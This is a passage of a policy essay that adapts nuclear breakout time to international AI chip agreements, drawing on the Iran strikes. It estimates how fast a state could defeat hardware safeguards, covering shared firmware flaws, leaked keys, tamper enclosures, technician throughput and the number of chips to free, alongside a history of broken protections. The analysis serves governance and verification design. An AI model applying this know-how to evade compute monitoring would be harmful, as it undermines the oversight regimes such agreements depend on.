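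Israel and the United States justified the attack by arguing that Iran was getting too close to being able to produce a weapon. A short breakout time was therefore part of the case for force, as the Arms Control Association had feared, although the public record does not show how much it influenced the decision. The two governments chose when to attack, and no breakout was under way, so this preventive strike is weak evidence of how they would behave if they had a fixed number of weeks to detect a breakout, agree on what it meant and act.

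In 12 days of bombing, the two countries destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, including Fordow. Albright's institute said the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The Foreign Policy Research Institute had correctly estimated that an attack would take no more than a few weeks, but it had expected the mountain to protect Fordow better.

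When the first strikes began, Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's yardstick, and nobody outside Iran has accounted for it since. American intelligence agencies concluded that the strikes had lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb from three to six months to between nine months and a year. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, left that estimate unchanged, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, which carries a Reuters report based on unnamed sources.

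Other analysts think the damage was greater. Albright's institute concluded that the 2026 strikes had severely set back Iran's ability to build a weapon (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*), and Albright points to the killing of leading scientists. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* found that American and Israeli assessments of the 2025 strikes differed on whether the setback would last months or years. On any of these estimates, the machines were much easier to destroy than the material they had already made. If the attackers had struck while the stock was still under the deal's cap, Iran would have had less than one bomb's worth of feed to recover, and at a far lower enrichment.

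The Arms Control Association had warned that an attack might also persuade Iran to seek a weapon as a deterrent. It is unclear whether Iran has done so. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in November 2026 that the country's nuclear doctrine had not changed "for now", according to JNS's *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile*. In June, *Western Analysts*, from the American religious news site The Yeshiva World, reported that Western officials saw a greater risk of a secret weapons effort than before the first strikes, but it did not establish that one had begun.

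### After the inspectors lost access

Nobody can estimate Iran's breakout time without reliable information about its centrifuges and its uranium, and outsiders lost both kinds of information in June 2025. A year later the IAEA could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that IAEA inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the third quarter of 2026. The Congressional Research Service's October 2026 brief gives no official breakout estimate later than May 2025.

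The press has filled the gap by reporting a different estimate as breakout time. Israel National News' *US report* gave Iran's "breakout time" in May 2026 as nine months to a year, but the intelligence agencies had estimated how long Iran would need to build a bomb. A reader who compared this with the earlier one-week figure would conclude that the strikes had restored nearly all of the time the deal had provided.

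Iran's real breakout time could be weeks or years. Araghchi says the uranium is under rubble and Iran has no plan to recover it. If that is true and Iran has no working plant, it would have to rebuild before it could enrich anything, which might take years. If it has dug out 42 kg of the 60% material, enough for one weapon, and runs a small hidden plant like the one described above, it could finish enriching it in about seven weeks. US officials have said Iran has not resumed enrichment. In *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, Stephen N R also found no verified evidence in November 2026 that Iran had moved towards a weapon. But without inspections, the absence of evidence is much less reassuring than it was in 2024. Iran says inspectors must stay out of the bombed sites until the war permanently ends, so the attack also deprived other states of their best source of information.

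On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*.

Satellites have only partly replaced the inspectors. In late November 2026, Albright's institute described a fortified tunnel complex that Iran was building unusually fast at Behjatabad, about 60 km from both Isfahan and the Natanz area (Asharq Al-Awsat, *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع*). The analysts could date the first digging to within a few days in December 2025, but they could not tell what the site was for. They thought it might be for missiles or other major weapons, and could not rule out a nuclear purpose.

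## What breakout time means for AI chips

To break out, Iran had to do one kind of work, enriching uranium, and the IAEA had a standard figure for how much uranium one bomb required. A state breaking out of an AI agreement would have to defeat the safeguards on its chips and then train the forbidden model on them. These two steps depend on different things, so an estimate has to treat them separately. The AI literature has no settled way of doing this, and the breakdown below is original, adapted from the nuclear measure.

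### The definition and the test

Breakout time = defeat time + training time − overlap

Defeat time is the time from the decision to break out until enough chips for the training run are free of their safeguards. Training time is how long the run takes on the freed chips. The two overlap if the state starts training on the first freed chips while its technicians are still working on the rest.

Warning time = breakout time − detection lag

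Detection lag runs from the start of the breach until the evidence convinces other states that it is happening. An alarm or a satellite photograph does not end the lag if those states still disagree about what it means. Response time is how long they then need to choose and carry out a step that stops or offsets the breach. The safeguards pass the test if warning time is at least as long as response time.

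Suppose a state needs four months to free its chips from the safeguards and three to train the model, and other states become convinced after two months that it is breaking out. Breakout time is seven months and warning time is five, so any response that takes five months or less would arrive in time. If the state starts training a month before the last chips are free, both times fall by a month.

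The safeguards don't account for all of that time, because the state would need three months of training on unprotected chips too. The marginal delay is the breakout time with the safeguards minus the breakout time without them. For the same run on the same chips, this equals defeat time minus overlap, which is four months in the example, or three if the state starts training early.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, gives a similar test for two rival countries that pause AI development together. If the follower secretly carries on, the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. Gan writes this as D + ℓ < T, where D is the detection delay, ℓ is the time the leader needs to restart and T is the catch-up time. Subtracting D from both sides gives the test above, with catch-up time in place of breakout time.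 The numbers don't carry over directly, because catch-up time and breakout time end at different points and restarting is the only response in the model.

Gan's model also shows a weakness in using a single figure for detection lag, because detection is partly luck. In the model, evidence of cheating turns up at random at a rate of m times a month, so the chance of finding any within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With Gan's assumed payoffs and a 12-month window, a rate of 0.032 a month is enough to make cheating unattractive, though it gives only a 32% chance of catching the cheat in time. A 90% chance would take about six times as much monitoring. A government that uses the test therefore has to choose how sure it wants to be of catching cheating in time, and safeguards that fail the test at 90% confidence might still deter cheating.

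### What tamper protection adds

Tamper resistance lengthens defeat time, and tamper evidence shortens detection lag. Under the formula, adding a month to defeat time or cutting a month from detection lag gives one more month of warning.

Tamper-evident enclosures may be an easier way to gain breakout time than tamper-responding ones. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), engineers could probably build them faster because they would not need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism. The paper also describes a hybrid that derives the device's secret key from tiny physical irregularities in its enclosure, so opening the enclosure changes the irregularities and destroys the key.

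Tamper response can shorten detection lag or lengthen breakout time, depending on what the device does. In the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the keys that a device erases include the one it uses to sign reports. If outsiders expect regular reports, they can tell from the missing ones that something is wrong. If the device also ruins the chip, the state has to tamper more carefully or train for longer on fewer chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that there is not much evidence yet on how well such measures hold up in practice.

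Neither kind of protection can fully replace the other. Better detection can at most cut the lag to zero, which leaves warning time equal to breakout time. If breakout takes three months and a response takes four, even perfect seals and constant inspection won't be enough.

Making safeguards harder to break adds no warning time if other states notice nothing until training starts. Suppose defeat time rises from four months to eight. Breakout time and detection lag both grow by four months, so warning time stays the same. The forbidden model arrives four months later, which may be worth something, but the others have no more time to react. CNAS expects that stronger protection will eventually make physical inspections less necessary. This is true of protection that nobody can break. If a state can break it, the others need some way to detect the attack while it is under way, or the delay gives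 them no extra warning.

### Three meanings of the term

Writers on AI use "breakout time" for at least two other things.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to frontier AI development, listed "compute breakout time" among its open research questions in 2025. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) define it broadly as the time an actor would need to carry out particular prohibited AI activities, but their questions are mostly about secret chips. They ask how long China or North Korea would need to produce an H100-class chip from various realistic starting points, and how long a state would need to build a covert data centre, given different hardware safeguards.

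Using chips that the other parties don't know about is the AI version of sneak-out. Safeguards on known chips do little to lengthen the time this takes, and strong ones may make sneak-out more attractive. The time depends mainly on the chip supply chain and on how many chips were missed in the count when the agreement began. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, MIRI expects the parties to find and track a very large share of existing chips at the start, which would leave few for anyone to hide.

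Breakout time can also mean the time a state would need to get from the AI capabilities an agreement permits to gravely dangerous ones. A September 2026 proposal for a pause in AI development, modelled on the Iran deal, uses the term this way and aims for two to three years. This time includes research as well as computation. Negotiators could lengthen it by lowering the permitted level of capability or the number of chips each party may hold.

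These three times could be very different for the same state. It might need six months to unlock its declared chips and train a model, several years to make enough chips in secret, and only weeks to turn a strong permitted model into a dangerous one by further training. An estimate of one is therefore a poor guide to the others. Press reports confused two such measures when they gave the time Iran would need to build a bomb as its breakout time. From here on, "breakout time" means the time a state would need to unlock its known chips and complete a prohibited training run on them. Other states would still have to plan for whichever route gave them the least warning.

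### Preparation, open refusal and partial breakouts

Some ways of breaking out fit the definition awkwardly. A state could spend years learning to defeat the safeguards before it decides to break out. It might practise on chips it had reported as faulty, or on similar hardware bought openly. Defeat time starts at the decision, so it could be a few weeks even though the work took years.

The IAEA's conversion times deal with the same problem by assuming that the state has prepared everything else beforehand. Estimates for chips should probably also assume that the state already has a working method, unless there is good evidence against it. The defeat time is then the time needed to apply that method to thousands of chips. This assumption makes a big difference to which safeguards are worth having. A prepared state's defeat time is close to zero if years of research have produced a software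 patch that unlocks every chip at once. If each chip needs several hours in a laboratory, preparation may shorten the delay but can't remove it.

An agreement can also prohibit opening even one chip without permission. Other states might then discover the preparations before the decision to break out, so the detection lag would in effect be negative.

Another state might openly refuse to renew its operating licences. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a design in which chips would need these licences renewed frequently. The other parties would know about a refusal immediately, so warning time would be almost as long as breakout time.

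A simple licence controls whether a chip runs, not what it computes. A state could renew all its licences, immediately start the prohibited run, and announce its refusal to cooperate only when the licences ran out. If the licences last 90 days and the run takes 90 days, the state can finish without defeating them. With seven-day licences, it gets a week of training before the chips stop. The breakout calculation should therefore include the length of the licence. The state might also claim that it objects to the inspectors and has no plan to train anything. Other governments would know about the refusal on the first day but might take months to agree on what it meant. Iran announced its breaches of the nuclear deal in advance, and other governments still took years to act.

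A state can also free only some of its chips. Suppose it holds 100,000 H100s, can free 1,000 a day (a rate invented for this example), and wants to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days.

| Plan | Chips free at the end | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Free every chip, then train | 100,000 | 129 days |
| Free the number that gives the shortest total, then train | 54,000 | 108 days |
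| Train on each chip as soon as it is free | 76,000 | 76 days |
| Stop after a tenth of the chips, training on each as soon as it is free | 10,000 | 294 days |

Defeating the safeguards on more chips takes the state longer but shortens training, so it would look for the number of chips that minimizes the total time. No real cluster can use every chip the moment it comes free, so the fastest possible breakout in this example probably lies between 76 and 108 days.

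Freeing only a tenth of the chips takes 218 days longer than the quickest plan, but it could still be the better choice for the state if a small operation escaped notice for more than 218 days longer than a large one. The test should therefore use the plan that leaves other states the least warning time, which may not be the fastest.

### How chips differ from uranium

Physics sets the rough size of a bomb's worth of uranium, but nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to make a model dangerous, so negotiators would have to pick a number. If they measured breakout time to the legal limit, a stricter limit would appear to shorten it, because a run of 10^25 FLOP takes a tenth as long as one of 10^26 on the same chips. The Iran deal's negotiators avoided this problem by measuring the time to a bomb's worth of 90% enriched uranium, not the time Iran would need to exceed the 3.67% cap. An AI agreement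 likewise needs to measure how long a state would take to complete the smallest run that other states consider dangerous, which should be well above the legal limit.

Even a good estimate of that size will become outdated. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes a limit on training computation as a feasible warning indicator but not a permanent proxy for capability. Daley points out that a model can gain new capabilities without a new training run if it uses more computation to reason about each problem.

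A state needs to train a dangerous model only once, whereas one bomb would have given Iran very little. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of just a few. The largest open models fill about one terabyte, so a state could hide copies almost anywhere, and it could not prove to others that it had deleted them all. It could probably start using a new model soon after training it, while Iran would have needed months to turn its uranium into a weapon. A late response would therefore be much less useful than it would have been against Iran. Daley writes that monitors provide "information, not a warning" if they detect a run only after the state has trained and copied the model.

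The existing stock of chips is another large difference. The Iran deal removed nearly all of Iran's enriched uranium, but no AI power is likely to give up its chips, which also run its ordinary AI services. Chips resemble centrifuges more than uranium because a training run doesn't use them up. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let states keep their chips under monitoring. The paper acknowledges that this could make breakout time too short. It estimates that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure if the parties dismantled both the chips and their supply chain. It favors keeping the chips mainly for political reasons, and with some optimism that strong verification and a will to enforce the treaty would be enough.

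Most of the chips in use were also made without strong safeguards, and an unprotected chip has a defeat time of zero. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion, or $30,000 each. The draft treaty paper argues that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share. By the table's figures, a state with 10,000 unprotected H100s could complete the 10^26 FLOP run in about 290 days without defeating any safeguards, even if it also held a million protected chips.

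The stock of chips is also growing. If a party doubles its chips during an agreement and can unlock them twice as fast, breakout time falls even though the safeguards are as good as before. In Gan's model, which assumes that computing power doubles every six months, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. A government that takes ten months to detect cheating would meet a one-year standard, but it would be too late if the cheating began a year into the pause. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months from the start of the pause. The scenario is hypothetical, but the downward trend is hard to dispute. If an agreement lets the stock grow, its parties can't rely on a breakout time calculated when they signed it.

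Training methods improve too, so a model of a given capability needs less computation each year, whereas the formula for separative work gives the same answer today as in 2015. The draft treaty paper uses a historical average of a threefold reduction per year, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times. Progress also comes in jumps. On the paper's figures, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2 on its own, nearly two years of average progress.

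In the example above, where the state trains on each chip as it comes free, a threefold yearly improvement cuts breakout time from 76 days to 44 after one year and 25 after two. Breakout time falls less than threefold each year because a shorter run leaves the state less time to free chips. With a 60-fold yearly improvement, breakout time would be ten days after the first year. Barnett rates this kind of progress as almost impossible to reverse.

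*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that a smaller computation requirement does not by itself weaken a regime that monitors every chip individually. This is true as long as the monitoring works, because a small forbidden run is as visible as a large one. But once a state can defeat the monitoring, a smaller requirement helps it, because it has fewer chips to unlock and less training to do. The argument also fails if ordinary consumer computers become powerful enough for forbidden runs, because no one would be monitoring them.

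Limits on AI research could slow the fall. The draft treaty would restrict research that makes general AI more capable, and it estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

AI systems that do AI research would weaken this remedy. Inspectors can interview researchers and notice when they vanish into a secret programme, but a state that already has a capable model can run thousands of copies on its own chips. Barnett warns that such models could drive rapid progress in methods without any large training run. Enriched uranium, by contrast, doesn't help a state design better centrifuges. A state might do best to use its first freed chips to run AI systems that do research, then start its training run later with better methods. The computation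 needed for a dangerous training run would then fall during the breakout.

Gan's model assumes a strong version of this effect. For the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast at the end of the modeled period as at the beginning, and the leader covers the second half of the distance in about 3 of the 18 months. Most of the work in uranium enrichment also comes early, but engineers can calculate the enrichment curve exactly, while Gan had to assume the AI curve.

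### Is AI too unpredictable for the measure?

Ammann, one of the researchers behind flexHEG, and Hastings-Woodhouse, an independent writer, doubt that breakout time can be as useful for AI as it was for nuclear inspections (*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, 2025). They argue that nuclear inspectors can use it to decide how often to visit, but that it would be difficult to say how often AI inspectors should come. Nobody has a mature science of predicting improvements in AI, because new capabilities can appear unexpectedly and researchers don't understand well how training computation translates into performance.

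If breakout is defined as reaching a fixed number of FLOP, analysts do not have to predict what the model will be able to do. They need the number of chips, their speed and the rate at which a state could break their safeguards, all of which they can estimate at least roughly. A breach that starts just after one inspection can go unseen until the next, so the interval between inspections can be no longer than breakout time, minus response time, minus the time it takes to analyse the findings and convince other governments. With a breakout time of 76 days, a response time of 30 and 16 days for analysis and persuasion, inspectors would have to visit at least every 30 days.

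The limit does not remove the unpredictability, though, because negotiators still have to choose the number. Suppose they set it at a tenth of the smallest training run they consider dangerous. If training methods improve threefold each year, that margin lasts about two years. If they improve 60-fold, it lasts less than seven months, and a single advance on the scale of the transformer would use up most of it at once. The parties could review the limit every year and lower it as needed, but that would be too slow at the upper end of Barnett's range. Given a limit on computation, the objection is therefore mostly wrong about inspection schedules but mostly right about whether the limit will keep preventing dangerous models.

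Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse also point out that computations leave no physical traces. An inspector can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but can't look at a chip and see what it computed last month. Tamper evidence solves part of this problem, but only for chips that have it.

The two writers would rather rely on hardware checks such as flexHEG, which largely remove the need for an inspection schedule as long as the hardware is secure. If a state can defeat the hardware, the parties need a schedule again, and they must base it on an estimate of how long that would take.

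## How long a state would need to defeat the safeguards

For a state that has prepared, defeat time is almost entirely the time it needs to apply a known method to every chip. It can look for the method in secret, using a handful of chips, but it can't defeat the safeguards on thousands ahead of time without a large risk that other states will find out.

### Shared flaws and separate locks

The time needed depends mostly on whether defeating the safeguard on one chip defeats it on all of them. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, argues that if every chip's safeguard has the same software flaw, an attacker who finds it can cheaply disable them all. If each chip instead holds its own secret key that takes custom equipment to extract, the cost rises with the number of chips. Rohlf thinks a safeguard must impose at least that rising cost to be useful, and would have to be near perfect to stay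 useful for long.

*Tamper Resistance* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, describes the same difference between pay-TV cards and bank cards. Pay-TV companies often put one secret key in all their subscribers' cards, so a pirate who broke one card could make counterfeits in bulk, whereas a thief who breaks a bank card can steal only from that account.

A state could obtain a shared flaw in several ways before it breaks out. Rohlf expects states to extract and study the safeguards' firmware, and to try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. A state might also plant the flaw itself. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne point out that the parties to an agreement may help design and make the safeguards, which would let one of them add a weakness that the others miss. In *Hardware-Level Governance of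 AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers a state backdoor that spreads through a whole production run a more serious threat than state attacks on finished chips.

If the chips share a flaw, a state can defeat their safeguards in the time it takes to install new software. If a technician needs five minutes for each eight-chip server, about 130 technicians can install it on 100,000 chips in one working day.

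A method prepared in advance can go out of date, though. In the CNAS design, a chip won't run without current firmware. If the manufacturer finds and fixes the flaw before the state decides to break out, the state has to start again. Pay-TV companies similarly responded to pirate cards by switching their real cards to new keys, which cut off the pirates' customers until the pirates had repeated the attack. But an update can't repair a flaw in the circuits of chips already made, and a state that has openly broken out will not install further updates.

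### The arithmetic of freeing a fleet

Suppose a state wants to defeat the safeguards on 100,000 chips, and each chip takes eight hours of skilled work. It has 1,000 trained technicians who work eight hours a day with no days off. The job takes 800,000 hours and the technicians supply 8,000 hours a day, so the defeat time is 100 days.

All of these figures are assumptions. The table varies the hours per chip and the share of chips that the technicians ruin. If they ruin half, they have to work on 200,000 chips to end up with 100,000.

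| Skilled work per chip | No chips ruined | Half ruined | Nine in ten ruined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12.5 days | 25 days | 125 days |
| 8 hours | 100 days | 200 days | 1,000 days |
| 40 hours | 500 days | 1,000 days | 5,000 days |

The state may not have that many chips to spare. If it owns only 100,000 and ruins half of them while defeating the safeguards, it finishes in 100 days with 50,000 working chips, and the training run takes twice as long as it would with 100,000.

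The number of technicians is probably the easiest of these figures for a state to change, and 10,000 technicians would cut the 100 days to ten. Equipment may be harder to get. If each chip needs eight hours on a specialised machine, and the state has 100 machines running day and night, defeat time is 333 days however many people it hires. Petrie and Aarne likewise expect the feasibility of a large physical attack to depend on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and cost of each modification.

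Ansari argues that attacking thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for very capable states, but gives no figures. This seems too strong about money. Anderson writes that laboratories rent out one of the main tools for work on chip circuits for about a hundred dollars an hour. At that price, 800,000 hours of work on 100,000 H100s would cost $80 million, less than 3% of the price of the chips at $30,000 each. The work would cost as much as the chips only if each chip took 300 hours. Ansari's argument is stronger about time, since 300 hours per chip would keep 1,000 machines busy day and night for almost three and a half years.

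The state would not have to free every chip. If freeing a chip takes a technician eight hours, 1,000 technicians can free 1,000 chips a day, the rate in the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run. In that example, the fastest plan that finished freeing chips before training began was to free 54,000 chips, so the defeat time was 54 days.

A state can respond to a harder safeguard by freeing fewer chips, so making each chip ten times as hard to free makes the breakout only about three times as long. If a state frees r chips a day and the training run takes W chip-days, freeing N chips and then training on them takes N/r + W/N days. The total is smallest when N = √(rW), where it equals 2√(W/r). If the work per chip rises tenfold, to 80 hours, the best plan is to free about 17,000 chips in 170 days and train on them for another 170, which raises breakout time from 108 days to 340.

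### Designs that raise the cost per chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of tiny "security blocks" into each AI chip. Each block controls a small but essential function, such as some of the chip's addition or data routing. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence valid only for that number, and the block checks the signature and raises its allowance. Each authorised operation uses up part of the allowance, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip.

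An owner can't reuse an old licence, because the next random number will be different. No one can copy the signing key from the chip, because the issuer keeps it elsewhere. The chip stops unless it keeps receiving approval, so the scheme works even if the owner shields the chip from all outside signals.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the functions they control, whereas someone attacking a computer system usually needs to succeed only once.

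Small error rates add up when an attacker has to disable many blocks on each chip. If there are 5,000 blocks and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the chip, about 61% of chips survive. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, fewer than 1% do. Speed also matters, since 5,000 blocks take 83 hours per chip at one minute each, but less than an hour and a half at one second each. An attacker would need very precise tools and a high degree of automation.

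Petrie does not promise that the design would stop a state. The paper focuses on an attack by a secret private project with about $1 billion, and a state that openly attacks its own chips is a more ambitious case. The goal is to protect fleets of 10,000 chips or more, so an attacker who removes the safeguards from a few dozen chips has not defeated the design.

The thousands of blocks also share a design, and a logical flaw in it could free every chip, as could a stolen signing key or a route through the circuits that no block controls. Petrie's remedies include putting several different block designs on each chip, using different keys for different batches, and requiring several parties to sign each licence. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for the defences that makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found necessary. Nobody has built such a chip, so both views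 are untested.

FlexHEG instead relies on a sealed enclosure with sensors, such as a fine conducting mesh in the walls. If a state needs working chips, a tamper response such as a destructive voltage surge mainly increases the share of chips its technicians ruin.

Breakout time depends heavily on the size of the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think that larger enclosures, around a server tray or a whole rack, would be quicker to design and deploy, but concede that an attacker who opens one gets all the chips inside. Nvidia sells racks of 72 chips. If opening a sealed rack took eight hours, 1,000 technicians could open enough racks to get 100,000 chips in a day and a half. To match the 100 days of the original example, opening each rack would have to take 576 hours of skilled work.

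An attacker who learns a shared secret can also defeat an enclosure. In one design, breaking the seal destroys the key to firmware that the chip needs to run. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain that firmware only once to unlock all of its devices, and that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

Petrie and Aarne count four devices with the top US government rating for tamper protection, and no one has publicly broken them. Anderson says that a Swiss army knife is sometimes enough to defeat devices rated one level lower, so an agreement that required certification without specifying the level could get very little protection. Engineers would also have to adapt the best enclosures to AI chips, which give off up to 1,200 watts of heat each. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but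 find it difficult to estimate how much it would cost a state to defeat each additional device.

### Secret preparation and open defiance

CNAS considers covertly and openly adversarial settings, as well as a minimally adversarial one in which the chips' owners have little reason to attack the safeguards.

The same safeguard can have very different defeat times in these settings because secrecy limits how many people can work on an attack. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to trust only a few employees with a secret attack, although dozens took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. They think a state could involve hundreds of specialists in secret, and thousands if it defied an agreement openly. If each chip took one person eight hours, a secret team of 100 would need 1,000 eight-hour days to defeat the safeguards on 100,000 chips, and would have to hide the opened chips from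 inspectors all that time.

A state would probably develop its method and train its technicians in secret, then defeat the safeguards on most of its chips openly. Seals that only show tampering would do little to slow that last stage.

Several published figures could be mistaken for defeat times. CNAS's 18 months to four years is the time needed to develop safeguards, and the rough estimates of three and six months in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* are for writing licensing firmware. Petrie's figure of about one year covers only one of many possible attacks, guessing a valid licence for one type of security block.

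### How long past protections lasted

Manufacturers have tried for decades to stop owners from changing or copying what they buy. The times in the table run roughly from a product's launch to its first serious public break, except in the smartcard row, which gives Anderson's estimate of the work a break would take.

| Protection | How long it held | Who beat it | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper, a US government encryption chip, 1990s | almost no time | one researcher | not published |
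| PlayStation 2 check on accessories, 2000 | several years | makers of rival accessories | millions of dollars |
| Good smartcards, as of 2007 | about a year | skilled, determined attackers | over $1 million, without certain success |
| Xbox One games console, 2013 | more than ten years | an independent researcher | not published |
| Intel SGX, a protected area inside a processor, 2015 | about three years | university researchers | not published |
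| Nintendo Switch games console, 2017 | 13 months | independent hackers | not published |
| Nvidia mining limit, first version, February 2021 | under three weeks | Nvidia, by accident | nothing |
| Nvidia mining limit, stronger version, May 2021 | about a year | NiceHash, a mining marketplace | not published |
| Confidential computing on Intel and AMD server chips, 2022–23 | about three years | university researchers | under $1,000 in equipment |

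Nvidia's mining limit is the closest precedent, because it restricted what buyers could do with a chip they already owned. To keep its graphics cards for gamers, Nvidia roughly halved the speed at which new cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ether. It accidentally disabled the first version of the limit by releasing the wrong software. Miners recovered much of the lost speed on a stronger later version within months, and in May 2022 NiceHash announced that its software restored full speed on most of the cards. Anyone could download that software, so unlocking each card took almost no work.

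An operating licence might take longer to defeat than the mining limit did. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* notes that the mining limit had to tell one kind of work from another, whereas a licence check only has to establish whether the licence is valid. But a government in a breakout would have far stronger reasons to succeed than miners, who were after a modest profit.

The safeguards on Microsoft's Xbox One lasted about ten times as long as those on Nintendo's Switch, though both are game consoles. The Switch used an Nvidia processor with a flaw that Nintendo could not repair on the millions of consoles it had already sold. The Xbox One may have lasted longer partly because Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a separate mode, which removed one motive for attacking it.

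IBM's 4758, a security processor that banks used in the early 2000s, has perhaps the best record of any commercial device. Anderson and his students at Cambridge worked on it from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way to beat its hardware, but they did find flaws in the banking software most of its users ran that let them extract secrets. The Clipper chip failed because of its protocol, not its tamper protection, which its makers had claimed would withstand a very well-funded adversary.

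Safeguards also get weaker as people find new attacks. Anderson advised a chip maker on security in 2001, and the design included defences against all the attacks the advisers knew about. By 2009 a Cambridge colleague had found a new and much cheaper attack. AI chips stay in use for several years and the designers of their safeguards can't change the hardware afterwards, so an agreement would have to allow for attacks that nobody knew about when the agreement began.

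The confidential-computing cases matter most for safeguards on existing chips. Confidential computing lets a processor prove to outsiders which software it is running, and some proposals for verifying AI training depend on it. Intel's SGX was broken repeatedly from 2018 onwards, and Ansari lists several of these breaks as a warning. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security firm showed that someone with physical access could also defeat the newer versions on current Intel and AMD server chips, and use this to undermine Nvidia's version for AI chips. Ignoring physical attacks is reasonable when a cloud company is protecting its customers from one another, but in a breakout the likely attacker owns the building that houses the chips.

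### From hackers to a state

Most of the attackers in the table were individuals, small firms or university groups. A state would have more people, better laboratories and possibly a spy at the manufacturer. The iPhone's security processor has largely held up, but Rohlf argues that its attackers had much less to gain than a government trying to escape export controls, so its record is weak evidence of how a safeguard on AI chips would fare. We should therefore expect a government that has had protected chips for a few years to have a way to defeat the safeguards on at least some of them.

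The record is much weaker evidence of how long a state would take to apply a slow physical method to 100,000 chips, because nobody in the table had a reason to spend eight hours on each of that many devices. Pirates and hobbyists look for flaws that work on every device, and give up or wait if they can't find one.

Smartcards offer a partial comparison. Anderson reports that a laboratory in China would reconstruct the circuit of a typical smartcard for about $30,000, after which each further card of that type only needs its memory read out. Defeating AI chip safeguards also involves developing a method and then applying it to each chip. Smartcards are easier in that a pirate needs only the secret from a card and can often destroy the card to get it, whereas a state needs each chip to work at close to full speed afterwards, alongside thousands of others.

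AI chips have much finer circuits than smartcards, which makes them harder to alter. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, write that attacks on larger chips can be harder to carry out but also harder to detect, and that some aspects of hardware attacks are becoming easier. They list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

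### The missing estimate

There seems to be no published estimate of how many months a state would need to free a large number of AI chips from any of these safeguards. The closest is probably Anderson's figure of a year and a modest budget of a million dollars to find a way into one smartcard. The Chip Security Act would require estimates of tampering costs, which could help if the Commerce Department published them and separated the cost of developing a method from the cost of using it on each chip.

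Until then, any estimates have to come from examples like those above, and the ranges are wide. A licence check that exists only in the firmware of today's chips would probably take a prepared state days to defeat, because a single flaw is likely to work on all of them. For a good enclosure around each chip, two to four months seems a fair central guess if the state has a thousand technicians, the work takes about a day per chip and few chips are ruined, though a few weeks or more than a year would not be surprising. Embedded off-switches could in principle hold for years, but only if their designers have avoided every shared flaw.

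Averaging over the chance of a shared flaw would be misleading. Suppose a safeguard would normally take 100 days to defeat, and negotiators think there is a 30% chance that a state already knows of a shared flaw in it. The average is about 70 days, but the state would need either about 100 days or almost none, and the other parties might not find out which until it had begun.

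## How long the prohibited training run would take

Once a state has freed its chips, the time it still needs is mostly a matter of arithmetic:

Training time = FLOP in the run / (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved)

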